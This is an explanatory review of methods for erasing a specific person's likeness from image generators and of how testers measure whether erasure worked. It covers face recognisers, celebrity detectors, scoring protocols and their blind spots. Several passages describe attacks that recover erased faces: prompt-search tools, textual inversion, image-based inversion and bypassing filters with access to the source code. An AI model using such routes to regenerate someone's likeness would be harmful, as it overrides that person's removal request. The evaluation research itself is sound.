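# Measuring whether a specific person has truly been erased from an image generator

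## How a person is removed from an image generator and how the result is checked

An image generator is a program that produces new pictures, usually from a written description. Many can draw real people, so a user who types a film star's name gets a face that most viewers would know. Erasure is a change meant to stop a generator from producing the likeness of one individual, the target person. Researchers also call this identity unlearning, or treat it as a case of "concept erasure", which covers objects and art styles too. To show that a method works, they usually generate images with the altered generator and run a face recognition model on them. They report success if the model seldom identifies the target person. The strength of this evidence depends on the face recognition model as well as the generator.

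### How a generator comes to draw someone

Much of the research on erasure uses Stable Diffusion, a family of text-to-image diffusion models that anyone can download. Developers of a diffusion model add random noise to a huge collection of images, in amounts from slight to total, and train a neural network to predict the noise so that a program can subtract it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and uses the network to remove a little at a time, typically over 25 to 50 steps. A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so the same request with ten different seeds gives ten different pictures.

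The written request, or prompt, steers the process. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text encoder splits the prompt into word fragments and turns each fragment into a list of numbers, as Shivam, Adjeroh and colleagues (2026) explain in *Counterfactual Feature Steering for Adjacency-Preserving Identity Unlearning*. The denoising network uses those lists at every step through cross-attention, a mechanism that sets how much weight each word has in each patch of the picture. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) observe in *MACE* that a concept appears in an image only if its words have heavy weight in some of the patches. A celebrity's name therefore has heavy weight where the face is forming. The model learns to link the name to the face from its training data, billions of captioned pictures from the web.

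*How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* (Verma, Rassin and colleagues, 2024) estimated how many training images of a person a generator needs before the faces it generates begin to resemble the real one. The study chose 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, estimated how often each appeared in the training data, and generated 1,000 images of each. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, the threshold was about 234 images for politicians and 364 for celebrities. For version 2.1, which was trained on a larger collection, it was 369 and 527. These estimates come from comparing different people, not from retraining a generator, and some people fit them badly. Cacee Cobb appeared in 706 images but alone in only six, and the generator drew her poorly. Thandiwe Newton had just 172 images under that name, but the generator drew her well because another 12,177 used the spelling "Thandie". The text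 encoder converts the two spellings into nearly the same numbers, so blocking one name may not block the person.

Some generators can draw a specific person without being given a name. They use a face recognition model, or recogniser, which is trained to convert pictures of faces into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are similar for the same person and dissimilar for different people. ArcFace, a widely used recogniser, produces 512 numbers per face. *Arc2Face* (Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues, 2024) adapts Stable Diffusion to generate faces from ArcFace embeddings. Every prompt is the caption "photo of a person", with the embedding inserted before the last word. The training data contained about 21 million images of a million people. Given one photograph, Arc2Face draws new pictures of that face in other poses and lighting. Since any face has an embedding, the person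 need not be famous or even have appeared in the training data, which makes it harder to say what erasing them would mean.

### Who asks for removal, and what developers change

In November 2026 Judi Dench, Cate Blanchett and other actors signed an open letter from the British union Equity asking the UK government for "personality rights" against unauthorised deepfakes (Euronews, *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government*, 2026). Families of the dead have also objected. OpenAI paused depictions of Martin Luther King Jr. in its video app Sora 2 after his daughter complained (Fortune, 2025). People with no public profile have the same interest. In July 2026 Meta let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person in a generated image. Meta did not notify the people depicted, who had to opt out if they objected (Axios, *Meta's new AI image maker draws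 fire over consent*, 2026). It withdrew the feature within the week (Bueno Rebolledo and Dey, Reuters, *Meta scraps AI image feature days after launch following privacy backlash*). Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026), in *PIU*, add a legal motive, citing the rights to erasure in European and Californian privacy law.

A company that runs a generator on its own servers can honour a removal request without altering the generator. In *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025), Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour at OpenAI, announced an opt-out list for anyone its models could depict. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes filters that can enforce company policies by checking the prompt, then any uploaded picture, then the finished image before the user sees it. But Lu and colleagues point out that users with access to the source code can easily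 bypass such filters, and anyone who downloads Stable Diffusion has that access. This is the main reason to change the generator itself.

Broadly, erasure methods either weaken the link between a request and a face or point the request at another face. *MACE* mostly weakens the link, by training small additions to the network that lower the weight of the target person's name in the image patches where that person would appear. It also adjusts the surrounding words, because they pick up traces of the name and can bring the face back without it.

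Redirection means pointing the request elsewhere. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a simple version. The researchers generate 64 pictures of a person such as Brad Pitt, edit each into a picture of "a man", and train the generator on the pairs. Cancino Estrada and colleagues redirect Arc2Face to the face of a chosen "anchor" person. They use a specific person because steering the generator towards nobody in particular still produces a generic face and may reduce picture quality.

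Some methods leave the generator's stored weights unchanged. Shivam and colleagues edit the text encoder's internal signals while it runs, and say that this won't stop someone who controls the code. In *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One*, Tok (2026) puts a small adapter in front of Arc2Face to rewrite the incoming embedding. Arc2Face can still generate images of the target person if someone removes the adapter. Whether this counts as erasure depends on what the developer claims.

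### The usual check

A tester first fixes the prompts and the seeds. For a generator that works from names, the prompts contain the target person's name, often in a request for a plain portrait. For Arc2Face, the tester supplies photographs instead of names. Tok used three photographs of each of 30 target people and eight seeds per photograph, for a total of 720 attempted images.

A face detector then crops the face in each image, or the largest if there are several. The tester has to decide how to handle images with no detectable face, which Tok leaves out of the count.

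Next the recogniser computes an embedding for the cropped face. The tester compares it with embeddings of real photographs of the target person, called reference photographs. The similarity score is usually the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and negative when the angle is wider than that. The reference photographs should not include any that the eraser trained on, since a generator might stop matching those pictures but still draw the person. Tok keeps the training and reference photographs separate. *IREU* (2026), which removes people from portrait generators driven by a photograph, reports average similarity separately for photographs that the method used and those it did not.

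The tester can turn the score into a verdict through verification or closed-set identification. In verification, the tester checks whether the face matches one given person, and declares a match if the score reaches a chosen threshold. In closed-set identification, the tester picks the person on a fixed list whom the face most resembles, so the result is always someone on the list, even if the resemblance is poor.

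These can disagree about the same face. Suppose an embedding had two numbers instead of 512. The target person's reference photograph has the embedding (1, 0), another person on the list has (0, 1), and the generated face has (0.6, 0.8). All three have length one, so the cosine is just the sum of the products:

- with the target person, 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.6;
- with the other person, 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

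With a threshold of 0.5, verification declares a match with the target person. Closed-set identification names the other one.

Tok's experiment counts an image as showing the target person only if the similarity score reaches a threshold and the target person is also the closest match in a comparison group of seven people. Under the best of four redirection policies, no image met both conditions, so the reported rate was zero. That result depends on requiring both conditions. The median similarity to the target person was 0.23, above the threshold of 0.1465, so at least half of the images would probably have counted as matches on the threshold alone. This doesn't mean the redirection failed, because the replacement people were chosen from the target person's nearest lookalikes, and a perfect picture of a lookalike may also reach a low threshold.

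The last step is to report a result, and papers report different measures. Lu and colleagues used a celebrity classifier, which picks a name from a fixed list. It recognised 100 celebrities in 96.48% of images before erasure and 4.31% after. They also generated images of 100 celebrities they wanted to keep, and recognition of those fell from 93.88% to 84.56%. Cancino Estrada and colleagues report an average similarity score, which fell from 0.78 to 0.31 after erasure, but do not say whether either score counts as a match. Tok reports the share of images that still match, which averaged 51.9% when the replacement was the most similar of three candidates and 0% when it was the least similar. All of these scores for the erased person go down when erasure works, but they measure different things, so a reader cannot compare them directly.

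### A missed match counts as success

Recognisers make two kinds of mistake. A false match identifies two different people as the same person, and the false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons with this result. A false non-match is a failure to match a person with themselves, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that fail in this way. Tok compared 23,856 pairs of photographs of different people and set the threshold so that 238 pairs passed, a false match rate just under 1%. This does not measure false non-matches, which requires pairs of pictures of the same person. If 30 out of 200 such pairs score below the threshold, the false non-match rate is 15%. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but increases false non-matches.

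Face recognition is often used for access control, such as unlocking a phone. A false match lets a stranger in, while a false non-match only makes the owner try again, so engineers keep the false match rate low and accept some false non-matches.

An erasure test turns this around. A leak is an image from the altered generator that does show the target person, and every leak that the recogniser misses goes down as an image in which erasure worked. Suppose 40 images out of 100 are leaks. A recogniser with a false non-match rate of 15% will find about 34 of them. One with a rate of 60% will find about 16, and the developer who used it will report an erasure that looks twice as good, from the same generator and the same pictures. More generally, if a share *L* of the images are leaks, the test can be expected to report

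*L* × (1 − false non-match rate) + (1 − *L*) × false match rate.

With a false match rate of 1%, the second term adds less than one image in this example. The result therefore depends almost entirely on the false non-match rate, which Tok's calibration does not measure.

Testers can partly guard against recogniser errors by running the same recogniser on images that ought to match. The 96.48% that Lu and colleagues obtained from the original generator is one such check. Tok provides another, using images meant to show people whom the eraser should leave alone. About 98% of these matched when Tok picked the people at random, and about 80% when they were the target person's lookalikes. Tok also rescored every image with a different recogniser, AdaFace, and the 51.9% became 49.5%. These results suggest that the recognisers could identify people in ordinary generated portraits. But an altered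 generator can also leak the target person's likeness in a distorted or half-changed face that a friend would know at once and a recogniser would reject, and tests on clean pictures don't measure how often that happens.

The face detector can make the developer's results look better than they are in the same way, before the recogniser runs. Lu and colleagues found that two earlier erasure methods left a smaller share of images with any face in them. In preliminary tests with a conventional detector setting, Tok lost so many faces that the figures mostly reflected the detector's failures, and a more sensitive setting was needed. If a tester counted images without a detected face as non-matches, an eraser that distorted every face beyond detection would get the best possible score, a match rate of zero.

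## What it can mean to say that a person has been erased

A match rate of zero describes the images that someone tested. The word "erased" usually promises more than that, and how much more depends on who is using it. Researchers and companies use it for at least four claims:

- The name claim: ordinary prompts containing the target person's name no longer produce the likeness.
- The text claim: no text prompt produces the likeness, however a user words it.
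- The any-input claim: nothing that a user can feed into the generator produces the likeness, including photographs, unfinished pictures and embeddings.
- The never-learned claim: the generator behaves like one that never learned the person.

Each claim is harder to establish than the one before, and many published tests address only the name claim. For example, *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* evaluates its method with GIPHY's celebrity classifier on 64 prompt templates, all of which contain the target person's name. A perfect score would show that prompts like these no longer work, but not what happens when a user leaves the name out.

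### How one claim can hold while the next fails

The easiest way to get around a blocked name is to use another name for the same person. Verma and colleagues counted 394 training images of the internet personality Belle Delphine under that name and 310 more under "Mary Belle". If an eraser weakens the link from "Belle Delphine" to her face but not the link from "Mary Belle", the name claim may hold while the text claim fails.

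Software can also search for a prompt that brings back an erased concept. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, applied seven erasure methods to ten kinds of object and three art styles. They did not test people, although other researchers use several of the same methods to remove celebrities. After erasure with one method, UCE, a classifier detected the erased concept in 4.4% of images made from ordinary prompts and in 26.8% of those made from prompts optimised by a search program called UnlearnDiffAtk.

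Some methods that withstand this search fail when the input includes a picture. With another method, RECE, UnlearnDiffAtk recovered the concept in only 7.2% of images. The researchers then ran the original generator for the first 10 of 50 steps and the altered generator for the rest. The concept appeared in 45.4% of these images, compared with 78.0% when the original generator ran all 50 steps. Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *VisualErase*, report a wider gap for a celebrity: a rival's erased model scored 0% under text-based tests and 94% under a test starting from an image.

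Text hardly matters for the portrait generators that *IREU* deals with, because the face comes from a photograph. If the target is a private person whose name the generator never learned, the name and text claims are true before any erasure, so only the any-input claim is worth testing.

The any-input claim can be true when the never-learned claim is false. Suppose a company's filter compares every picture the generator makes with photographs of the target person and blocks any match. If the filter never failed, no input would get the likeness out. But *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) points out that a filter needs information about whatever it blocks, so the system as a whole would still contain information about the person. It would also behave differently from a generator that never learned the person, which would sometimes draw a similar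 face by accident.

Because of those accidents, the never-learned claim does not guarantee the any-input claim either. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model may produce a phone number that developers removed from its training data, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Similarly, a generator trained on millions of faces can draw something close to a face that was not among them. If the never-learned claim is true, the likeness appears no more often than it would by chance.

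The direct way to check this is to train a second generator from scratch without the person and compare the two. Researchers often call this the "gold standard" of unlearning, but Bogen and colleagues list several problems with it. Somebody has to decide whether to leave out only portraits, or also family photographs and pictures with the person in the background. This choice affects what the generator can still draw. CommonCanvas, for example, was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, which excludes unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. It can still draw a recognisable Mickey because those images include people's own snapshots from places such as Disney World. Also, two generators trained on the same images can give noticeably different pictures for the same prompt, so a tester has to compare how often the likeness appears rather than individual pictures. Retraining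 is also expensive. Verma and colleagues estimated that retraining often enough to find one well-photographed person's imitation threshold would cost about $10 million.

*TRACE* (2025) sets a stricter standard, under which erasure is complete only if the generator has no distinguishable representation of the concept at any point during generation. Finished images alone cannot establish this, because the standard concerns the generator's internals.

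### Hard cases

Suppose the target person has an identical twin whom the generator also draws well. A faithful picture of the twin will match the target person's photographs. Taken literally, the any-input claim then requires the developer to erase the twin as well, even though the request was only to erase the target. Shivam and colleagues treat sparing related people as part of the task, and check, for example, whether a generator that no longer draws Barack Obama can still draw Joe Biden. They include people related by profession and social context, so many of the people they check look nothing like the target. With a true lookalike, the tester cannot tell from the picture alone whose face it is. The tester also needs to know what request produced the picture, and whether a generator that never learned the target person would have drawn the same thing.

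Redirection can harm someone whom none of the four claims covers. Cancino Estrada and colleagues choose the replacement face, or "anchor", by its closeness to the target person's face in the space of ArcFace embeddings. If the anchor is a real person, anyone who tries to make a degrading picture of the target person will get one of the anchor instead. This can happen even when the target person is perfectly erased, and a test that measures only similarity to the target person will not detect it. The anchor has as much reason to object as the target person had, but may never find out. A developer who uses redirection should therefore say whose face the replacement is and whether that person agreed.

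Descriptions without a name are harder to classify. "The actor who played Tyler Durden in *Fight Club*" contains no information about Brad Pitt's face. If that prompt produces his face, the face came from the generator, which is evidence against both the text claim and the never-learned claim. But a long physical description supplies the jaw, eyes and hairline, and a generator that never learned Pitt might assemble something close. Bogen and colleagues describe a similar problem with private facts, where a model retrained without one person's records may still reveal that person's health status by combining details in the prompt with what it learned from similar people. A likeness obtained from a full description contradicts the text claim as worded but is compatible with the never-learned claim.

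Names can also be ambiguous. *NAMESAKES* (Alper, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026), a study of which names image generators can draw, mentions that "Michael Jordan" is both a basketball player and a well-known machine learning researcher. Suppose the researcher asks to be removed, and a tester compares portraits generated for "Michael Jordan" with photographs of the researcher. The generator was probably already drawing the player, so the similarity is low both before and after removal, and the method can pass even if it changed nothing. If the developer instead blocks the name, users can no longer use it to generate the player either.

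Erasure can also appear to succeed for anyone who had too few training images for the generator to learn their face. The name claim was already true of them before erasure, so a result of zero afterward counts as evidence for the method only if the tester first shows that the original generator could draw the person.

### Memorised faces and invented faces

Given an unfamiliar name, a generator can still draw a convincing portrait by inventing a face from what the name suggests about sex, ethnicity and so on. Alper and colleagues wanted to distinguish such invented faces from memorised ones using only the generator's pictures, without a photograph of the person or access to the training data or the weights.

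The researchers collected 1,269 people from English Wikipedia, using page views to get a spread from the very famous to the little known. Each entry has a photograph and an altered version of the person's name. A program replaced each part of the name with the most similarly spelled name in a large pool, keeping the first letter. Jodie Foster became Jolie Fuster, and Idris Elba became Idrus Elga. None of the altered names matched any of the roughly 190,000 people on the Wikipedia list they sampled from. The researchers then asked four generators for four pictures of every name, real and altered, and computed ArcFace embeddings of the faces.

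The study's main probe, dispersion, measures how scattered one name's faces are. It is the average squared distance of the embeddings from their own mean. Since each embedding has length one, for four faces this works out as

dispersion = ¾ × (1 − *c*),

where *c* is the average similarity score between pairs of the four. If the faces have an average similarity of 0.6, the dispersion is 0.3. If they have an average similarity of 0.2, it is 0.6. A memorised face should come out much the same each time, so low dispersion suggests memorisation.

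The other probe, centroid similarity, takes the average embedding for one name and finds the most similar average among all the other names. Invented faces tend to fall into a few stock types, so their averages lie close together, whereas the average for a memorised face should lie farther from the others.

Alper and colleagues combined the probes and tested them on names not used in the fitting. One task was to predict how similar the generated faces would be to the Wikipedia photograph, and the table gives the share of the variation that the probes accounted for (R²). The other task was to tell real names from altered ones. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen real name looks more memorised than a randomly chosen altered one, so guessing gives 0.5.

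| Generator | R² for similarity to photograph | Accuracy, real or altered | AUC, all names | AUC, better-known half | AUC, lesser-known half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL-Base | 0.58 | 79% | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| SDXL-Turbo | 0.44 | 72% | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Flux1-Dev | 0.35 | 75% | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Flux1-Schnell | 0.33 | 75% | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.68 |

A good probe should give weaker results for lesser-known people, as these did, because there is nothing to detect when a generator has not memorised someone. Among the least-known tenth, the AUC was between 0.41 and 0.56, so the generators responded to these real names much as they did to made-up ones. The differences between generators are a more serious limitation. Dispersion alone accounted for 55% of the variation in similarity for SDXL-Base but only 14% for Flux1-Schnell. Flux1-Schnell is a distilled model, trained to work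 in very few steps, and such models tend to produce less varied pictures whatever the name. Alper and colleagues warn against relying on the probes alone to decide whether a generator has memorised a particular person.

Low dispersion can also be misleading when a person has been erased. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues found that some erasure methods replace a concept with much the same substitute every time, while others vary it. If a generator always draws the same substitute face, its low dispersion will look like memorisation of the target person. The generator does fail the never-learned claim, because one that had never learned the name would produce scattered faces. But only a comparison with photographs of the target can show that the recurring face belongs to somebody else.

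Even without the probes, the altered names let testers estimate chance resemblance. After a successful erasure, a portrait of "Jodie Foster" will probably still look a little like her, since the name suggests an English-speaking woman and such women's faces have something in common. "Jolie Fuster" suggests much the same, but no memorised face should be attached to it. The similarity between Jolie Fuster's portraits and Jodie Foster's photograph therefore estimates how much resemblance the name produces without any memory of the person. If that similarity is 0.10 and the altered generator's portraits of "Jodie Foster" also score 0.10, they show no sign that the generator retains anything of her. If they score 0.25 instead, it probably retains something.

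*NAMESAKES* does not report this comparison and leaves the evaluation of erasure methods to future work. The comparison can go wrong in two directions. An altered name might be so close to the original that it still produces the real face, as "Thandie" and "Thandiwe" Newton both did, and then the estimate of chance resemblance is too high. Alper and colleagues checked the altered names on SDXL-Base against 100 names made by shuffling first names and surnames. The altered names gave slightly more scattered faces (a dispersion of 0.58 against 0.55), whereas leftover memorisation would make the faces less scattered. Their average faces were also slightly more distinctive, which is weak evidence of memorisation. Alteration can also change what a name suggests. Shreyas Talpade became Shreyans Talmage, which swaps an Indian surname for an English one, and the faces may change too. The estimate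 is then likely to be too low, and an ordinary resemblance will look like a leak. Using several altered names for each person, and discarding those with the wrong associations, would reduce both errors.

### The argument from reconstruction

Das, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Do Concept Replacement Techniques Really Erase Unacceptable Concepts?*, argue that three leading methods, *MACE*, UCE and Moderator, do not erase celebrities at all. Their argument has five steps:

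1. A generator that has truly erased a person will not produce that person's likeness under any circumstances.
2. The same denoising network makes pictures from text and from other pictures, so erasing a person from its weights should work in both settings.
3. To reconstruct a picture that a user supplies, the network starts from noise derived from that picture and generates the content again. If the weights responsible for the person's face were gone, the face would not come back.
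4. Altered generators do reconstruct pictures of celebrities whom they are supposed to have lost.
5. So the weights responsible for those faces are still there, and the methods have not erased anyone.

The evidence for step 4 is strong. The researchers made 50 pictures of each of six celebrities with SDXL, because they knew of no suitable large set of labeled real photographs. They then had altered versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 reconstruct these pictures with an empty prompt. GIPHY's classifier identified the right person in 86% to 100% of the reconstructions, depending on the celebrity and the method. For the unaltered generator, the range was 84% to 94%.

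But in 16 of the 18 combinations of celebrity and method, the altered generator scored higher than the original. Removing Elon Musk from a generator should not make it better at drawing him, so the score probably reflects something other than what the generator has stored about him. Das and colleagues suspect that the erasure methods depend too much on the text, so they have nothing to act on when the prompt is empty.

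The weak point is step 3. The procedure, called DDPM inversion, relies on the formula for a single denoising step:

*z*ₜ₋₁ = *μ*ₜ(*z*ₜ) + *σ*ₜ*ε*ₜ.

Here *z*ₜ is the picture in a partly noised state, *μ*ₜ(*z*ₜ) is the network's prediction of the next, cleaner state, and *ε*ₜ is a random noise value that *σ*ₜ scales. In ordinary generation the program draws *ε*ₜ at random. In inversion it already has the supplied picture, so it makes noised versions of that picture and solves for the noise values that connect them:

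*ε*ₜ = (*z*ₜ₋₁ − *μ*ₜ(*z*ₜ)) / *σ*ₜ.

If the program then runs the same network with these noise values, the prediction cancels out and each state is recovered exactly. If the network predicts the face badly, the noise values carry more of it. Real reconstructions are less exact, partly because Stable Diffusion compresses pictures before working on them. But the algebra shows that a face can be reconstructed without the weights storing anything about that person.

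The experiment therefore needs a control to test whether the altered generator can reconstruct a stranger equally well. Das and colleagues compare the altered generators only with the unaltered one. A tester could take portraits that SDXL produces for altered names such as "Jolie Fuster", put them through the same procedure, and measure how closely each reconstruction matches the supplied face. This would require a face recogniser, since strangers are not on a celebrity classifier's list. If the strangers were reconstructed as accurately as the celebrities, the experiment would show only that the generator can reproduce a face it is given. If the celebrities were reconstructed clearly better than comparable strangers, that would be evidence that the generator still stores something about them.

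Other recovery tests need the same control. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues used textual inversion, which learns a new list of numbers to put in place of a word, and the concepts UCE had erased returned in 71.2% of images. People also use textual inversion to make a generator draw their own pets or faces from a few sample pictures, so some of the recovered likeness may come from the samples. In the test with unfinished pictures, the original generator starts each picture and the altered one finishes it. After 10 steps from the original generator, the concept returned in 62.1% of images with UCE but in only 3.2% with gradient ascent, which trains the network to make the concept less likely. But gradient ascent also did more damage to unrelated concepts, which a classifier recognised in 52.2% of images, against 75.0% for UCE. Its recovery rate may be low partly because the generator had become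 worse at drawing in general.

Das and colleagues' result counts against the any-input claim. A company that used one of these altered generators in an image-editing service could not promise that the service would never return a picture of the celebrity. But the experiment does not refute the never-learned claim, because a generator that never learned the celebrity might well return the picture too.

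## Celebrity classifiers as judges

Das and colleagues used the GIPHY Celebrity Detector to decide whose face appeared in each reconstructed picture. Lu and colleagues used it to test *MACE*, and Xiang and colleagues used it to test *VisualErase*. It is the most common judge in research on erasing people from image generators, although its makers built it for a different purpose.

### How the detector works

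GIPHY, which runs a searchable library of short looping animations (GIFs), built and released a detector that labels the celebrities in them so that users can search by celebrity name. Its engineers listed every celebrity named in the 50,000 most common searches on its platforms, more than 2,300 people (GIPHY, 2019). They trained a neural network on GIFs that already had labels, and looked online for more pictures of people who had few. The pictures of less famous people often showed someone else, so the engineers grouped those pictures by facial similarity and kept the large groups that looked consistent.

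The detector finds faces with MTCNN, a standard program. For each face, the neural network then gives the names on the list confidence scores. The name with the highest score is the top-1 answer, and top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which that answer is correct. This is closed-set identification, so the detector labels even a stranger as a celebrity. Hive's *Celebrity Recognition*, a commercial service, instead returns "No Match" if a face does not belong to a celebrity.

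A detector that can only choose from a fixed list of celebrities can also miss a leak. Suppose an altered generator draws a slightly changed version of the target's face, and the detector scores the target 0.40 and another actor 0.42. The image counts as a successful erasure, but it would count as a leak if the other actor were not on the list. The result therefore depends partly on who else is on the list, which was based on GIPHY searches from before 2019.

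GIPHY advertises 98% accuracy for its detector. The figure comes from a test on almost 1,000 of its more popular celebrities, in which the detector had 98% precision at 75% coverage. This means that 98% of its answers were correct after the least confident quarter was excluded. Top-1 accuracy in an erasure test includes low-confidence answers. The announcement has no separate figure for the less popular celebrities, whose training pictures were the least reliable.

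### The MACE protocol

In 2024 Lu and colleagues built a test around the detector that other researchers could repeat. They chose 200 celebrities and divided them into an erasure group of 100 and a retention group of 100 whom the generator should still be able to draw. They then altered Stable Diffusion 1.4 to remove one, five, ten or all 100 people in the erasure group. The prompts came from five templates:

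- a portrait of the person;
- a sketch of the person;
- an oil painting of the person;
- the person in an official photo;
- an image capturing the person at a public event.

The largest experiment generated five images per template for each person, or 2,500 images for each group. The smaller experiments each used 250 images of erased people, so the single-person test had 250 images of Melania Trump and the ten-person test had 25 of each person.

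Researchers still use this protocol. *TEA* (Farashah, Shi and colleagues, 2026) follows it for one, five and ten people, with the same names and number of images. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Shi, Farashah and colleagues, 2026) uses the same celebrities but puts an erased person and a retained person in the same prompt. Das and colleagues (2025) and Xiang and colleagues (2026) kept the detector but chose their own celebrities and images.

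A generator that could no longer draw anybody would do perfectly on the erased people. Lu and colleagues therefore combine the results for the two groups into one score:

*H* = 2 / (1/(1 − *Acc*ₑ) + 1/*Acc*ₛ).

*Acc*ₑ is the top-1 accuracy for erased people, which should be low, and *Acc*ₛ is the top-1 accuracy for retained people, which should be high. *H* is the harmonic mean of 1 − *Acc*ₑ and *Acc*ₛ. It equals 1 if the detector recognises every retained person and no erased one, and it is close to 0 if either part fails badly. For *MACE*, with 100 people erased, *Acc*ₑ was 0.0431 and *Acc*ₛ was 0.8456:

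- 1/(1 − 0.0431) = 1.045;
- 1/0.8456 = 1.183;
- *H* = 2/(1.045 + 1.183) = 0.898.

The unaltered generator scores 0.068 because it still draws nearly all the people meant to be erased. An ordinary average would have given it 0.49.

The harmonic mean can still hide how often the detector recognises the erased people, which matters most to someone who asked to be removed. Two incomplete versions of Lu and colleagues' method had similar scores, 0.467 and 0.487, but the detector still recognised the erased people in 67.79% of images with the first and only 0.08% with the second. The second version scored only slightly higher because the detector also recognised the retained people in just 32.16% of images. Similarly, Farashah and colleagues report that a rival method, GLoCE, had a slightly higher *H* than theirs when erasing five or ten people, even though the detector still recognised the erased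 people in 5.2% of GLoCE's images, compared with less than 1% of their own.

*Acc*ₑ is also an average over everyone in the group. In the largest *MACE* experiment, 4.31% of 2,500 images is about 108. These might be one or two images of each person, or they might include every image of four people whom the method completely failed to erase. Checking whether a specific person has been erased therefore requires the figure for that person.

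*MACE* can take a list of people to preserve, and Lu and colleagues gave it the retention group. The 84.56% figure for retained people therefore measures how well the method protected the people on that list. *MACE* may have done more damage to celebrities in neither group.

### People the test leaves out

GIPHY's detector can only return names on its list. For a private person, or anyone who became famous after GIPHY compiled the list, top-1 accuracy is therefore zero before and after erasure, whatever the generator produces. This makes the test useless for most of the people whom strangers could put in generated images when Meta briefly opened public Instagram accounts to its generator. A tester could retrain the detector to include a new person, but this would require photographs of that person, and it would be simpler to compare the generated faces with those photographs directly.

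For the *MACE* test, Lu and colleagues selected only celebrities on the list whom the detector recognised in portraits by Stable Diffusion 1.4 with more than 99% accuracy. This ensured that the generator could draw everyone in the test before erasure. But they also used the detector to score the results, so the test cannot show how often the detector would miss a leak of someone it recognises only 80% of the time. The test also excludes people whom the generator draws just well enough for a friend to recognise, and they may want to be removed too.

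Even for this selected group, recognition was less reliable in the test itself, where the unaltered generator scored 96.48% and 93.88%, both below 99%. The sketches and oil paintings may have been harder to recognise than the portraits Lu and colleagues used for selection. Some decline is also normal when researchers pick the highest scorers on one set of images and then test them on another.

The smaller versions of the test involve very few people. Farashah and colleagues erased Melania Trump in one experiment, five other people in the next, and those five plus five more in the last. Their results for erased people therefore cover 11 people, although they generated 750 images.

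Every template also contains the person's name, so a good result supports only the claim that the name no longer produces the person. Farashah and colleagues erased ten celebrities, then tried to bring them back using UnlearnDiffAtk, a prompt-search program with full access to each altered generator. It succeeded in 38% of 50 images for GLoCE, although only 5.2% of GLoCE's images were recognisable under the ordinary templates. The rate was 76% for UCE, 92% for an older method called ESD, and 4% for *TEA*.

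### Images without a face

The *MACE* protocol counts an image with no detectable face as a successful erasure. Farashah and colleagues measured how often the detector found any face in images of the erased celebrities, to see which methods benefited from this rule. The figures below are based on 250 images per experiment.

| Method | What it changes | Images with a detected face |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | Denoising network | 66.0% to 73.6% |
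| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 70.8% with one person erased, 82.8% with five |
| DES | Text encoder | 75.2% with ten people erased |
| SAFREE | Encoded prompt, during generation | 90.0% to 94.0% |
| *TEA* | Text encoder | At least 96.8% |
| UCE | Cross-attention weights | More than 98% |
| GLoCE | Small modules added to the denoising network | More than 98% |

ESD and AdvUnlearn gained the most, and DES also gained when it erased ten people. Lu and colleagues saw fewer faces from only two methods, both versions of ESD. For UCE and GLoCE, a low recognition rate is almost entirely due to changed faces.

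The effect on the combined score can be large. If an eraser makes 34% of the target's images faceless and leaves the target's face intact in the rest, *Acc*ₑ is 0.66. If recognition of the retained people stays at the unaltered generator's 93.88%, *H* rises from 0.068 to about 0.50, even though every face the generator draws for the target's name is still the target's.

A tester can correct for this by dividing the recognition rate by the share of images with a face. If the detector recognises the target in 20% of all images and finds a face in 66%, it recognises the target in about 30% of the images with a face. Both percentages are needed. The person who asked for removal may be satisfied with a picture of an empty room, so the 20% is a fair measure of how often the likeness appears. The 30% shows how often the generator still draws the target when it draws a face. The face-finding program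 may miss faces that are sketched or at an angle, so someone has to check a sample of the images in which it found none.

### Eight pictures flagged as Taylor Swift

The detector can also mistake somebody else for the target. Xiang and colleagues erased Taylor Swift from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then tried to recover her with several attacks. For three programs that search for effective prompts, the detector named Swift in two, two and four out of 50 images each (4%, 4% and 8%). The researchers inspected all eight images, judged that none showed recognisable features of Swift, and concluded that the detections were false alarms. They printed the eight images and left the original percentages in their results.

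They could be right, since a classifier with a closed list has to give every stranger some celebrity's name. But the list has more than 2,300 names, so if each were equally likely, Swift's would come up less than once in 2,000 faces. It came up in eight of 150 images. The names are not equally likely, though, and prompts that aim to recover Swift may produce women who look somewhat like her.

The researchers' own training data provide a better comparison. They took 50 pictures of Swift and used an image editor to make six versions of each, replacing her face with an invented young woman's, with instructions to keep the pose, expression and hairstyle. The detector did not place Swift among its top 20 names for any of the 300 results. In the three prompt-search attacks, it also flagged none of the images from a generator altered with a rival method, STEREO.

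These comparisons are imperfect. Prompt-search programs can produce distorted faces that confuse a classifier, and the researchers may have adjusted the image editor until the detector stopped finding Swift. STEREO may also have produced fewer faces. Still, the detector does not seem to confuse Swift with similar-looking women very often. Some of the eight images may contain traces of her face that the researchers did not notice. Their explanation leaves out the attack that starts from an image, in which the detector flagged 6%.

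The people who developed the method should not be the ones who judge the images. They knew where the images came from and had an interest in finding false alarms. They also report inspecting only the flagged images, which can only lower the count of leaks, because nobody looks for leaks the detector missed.

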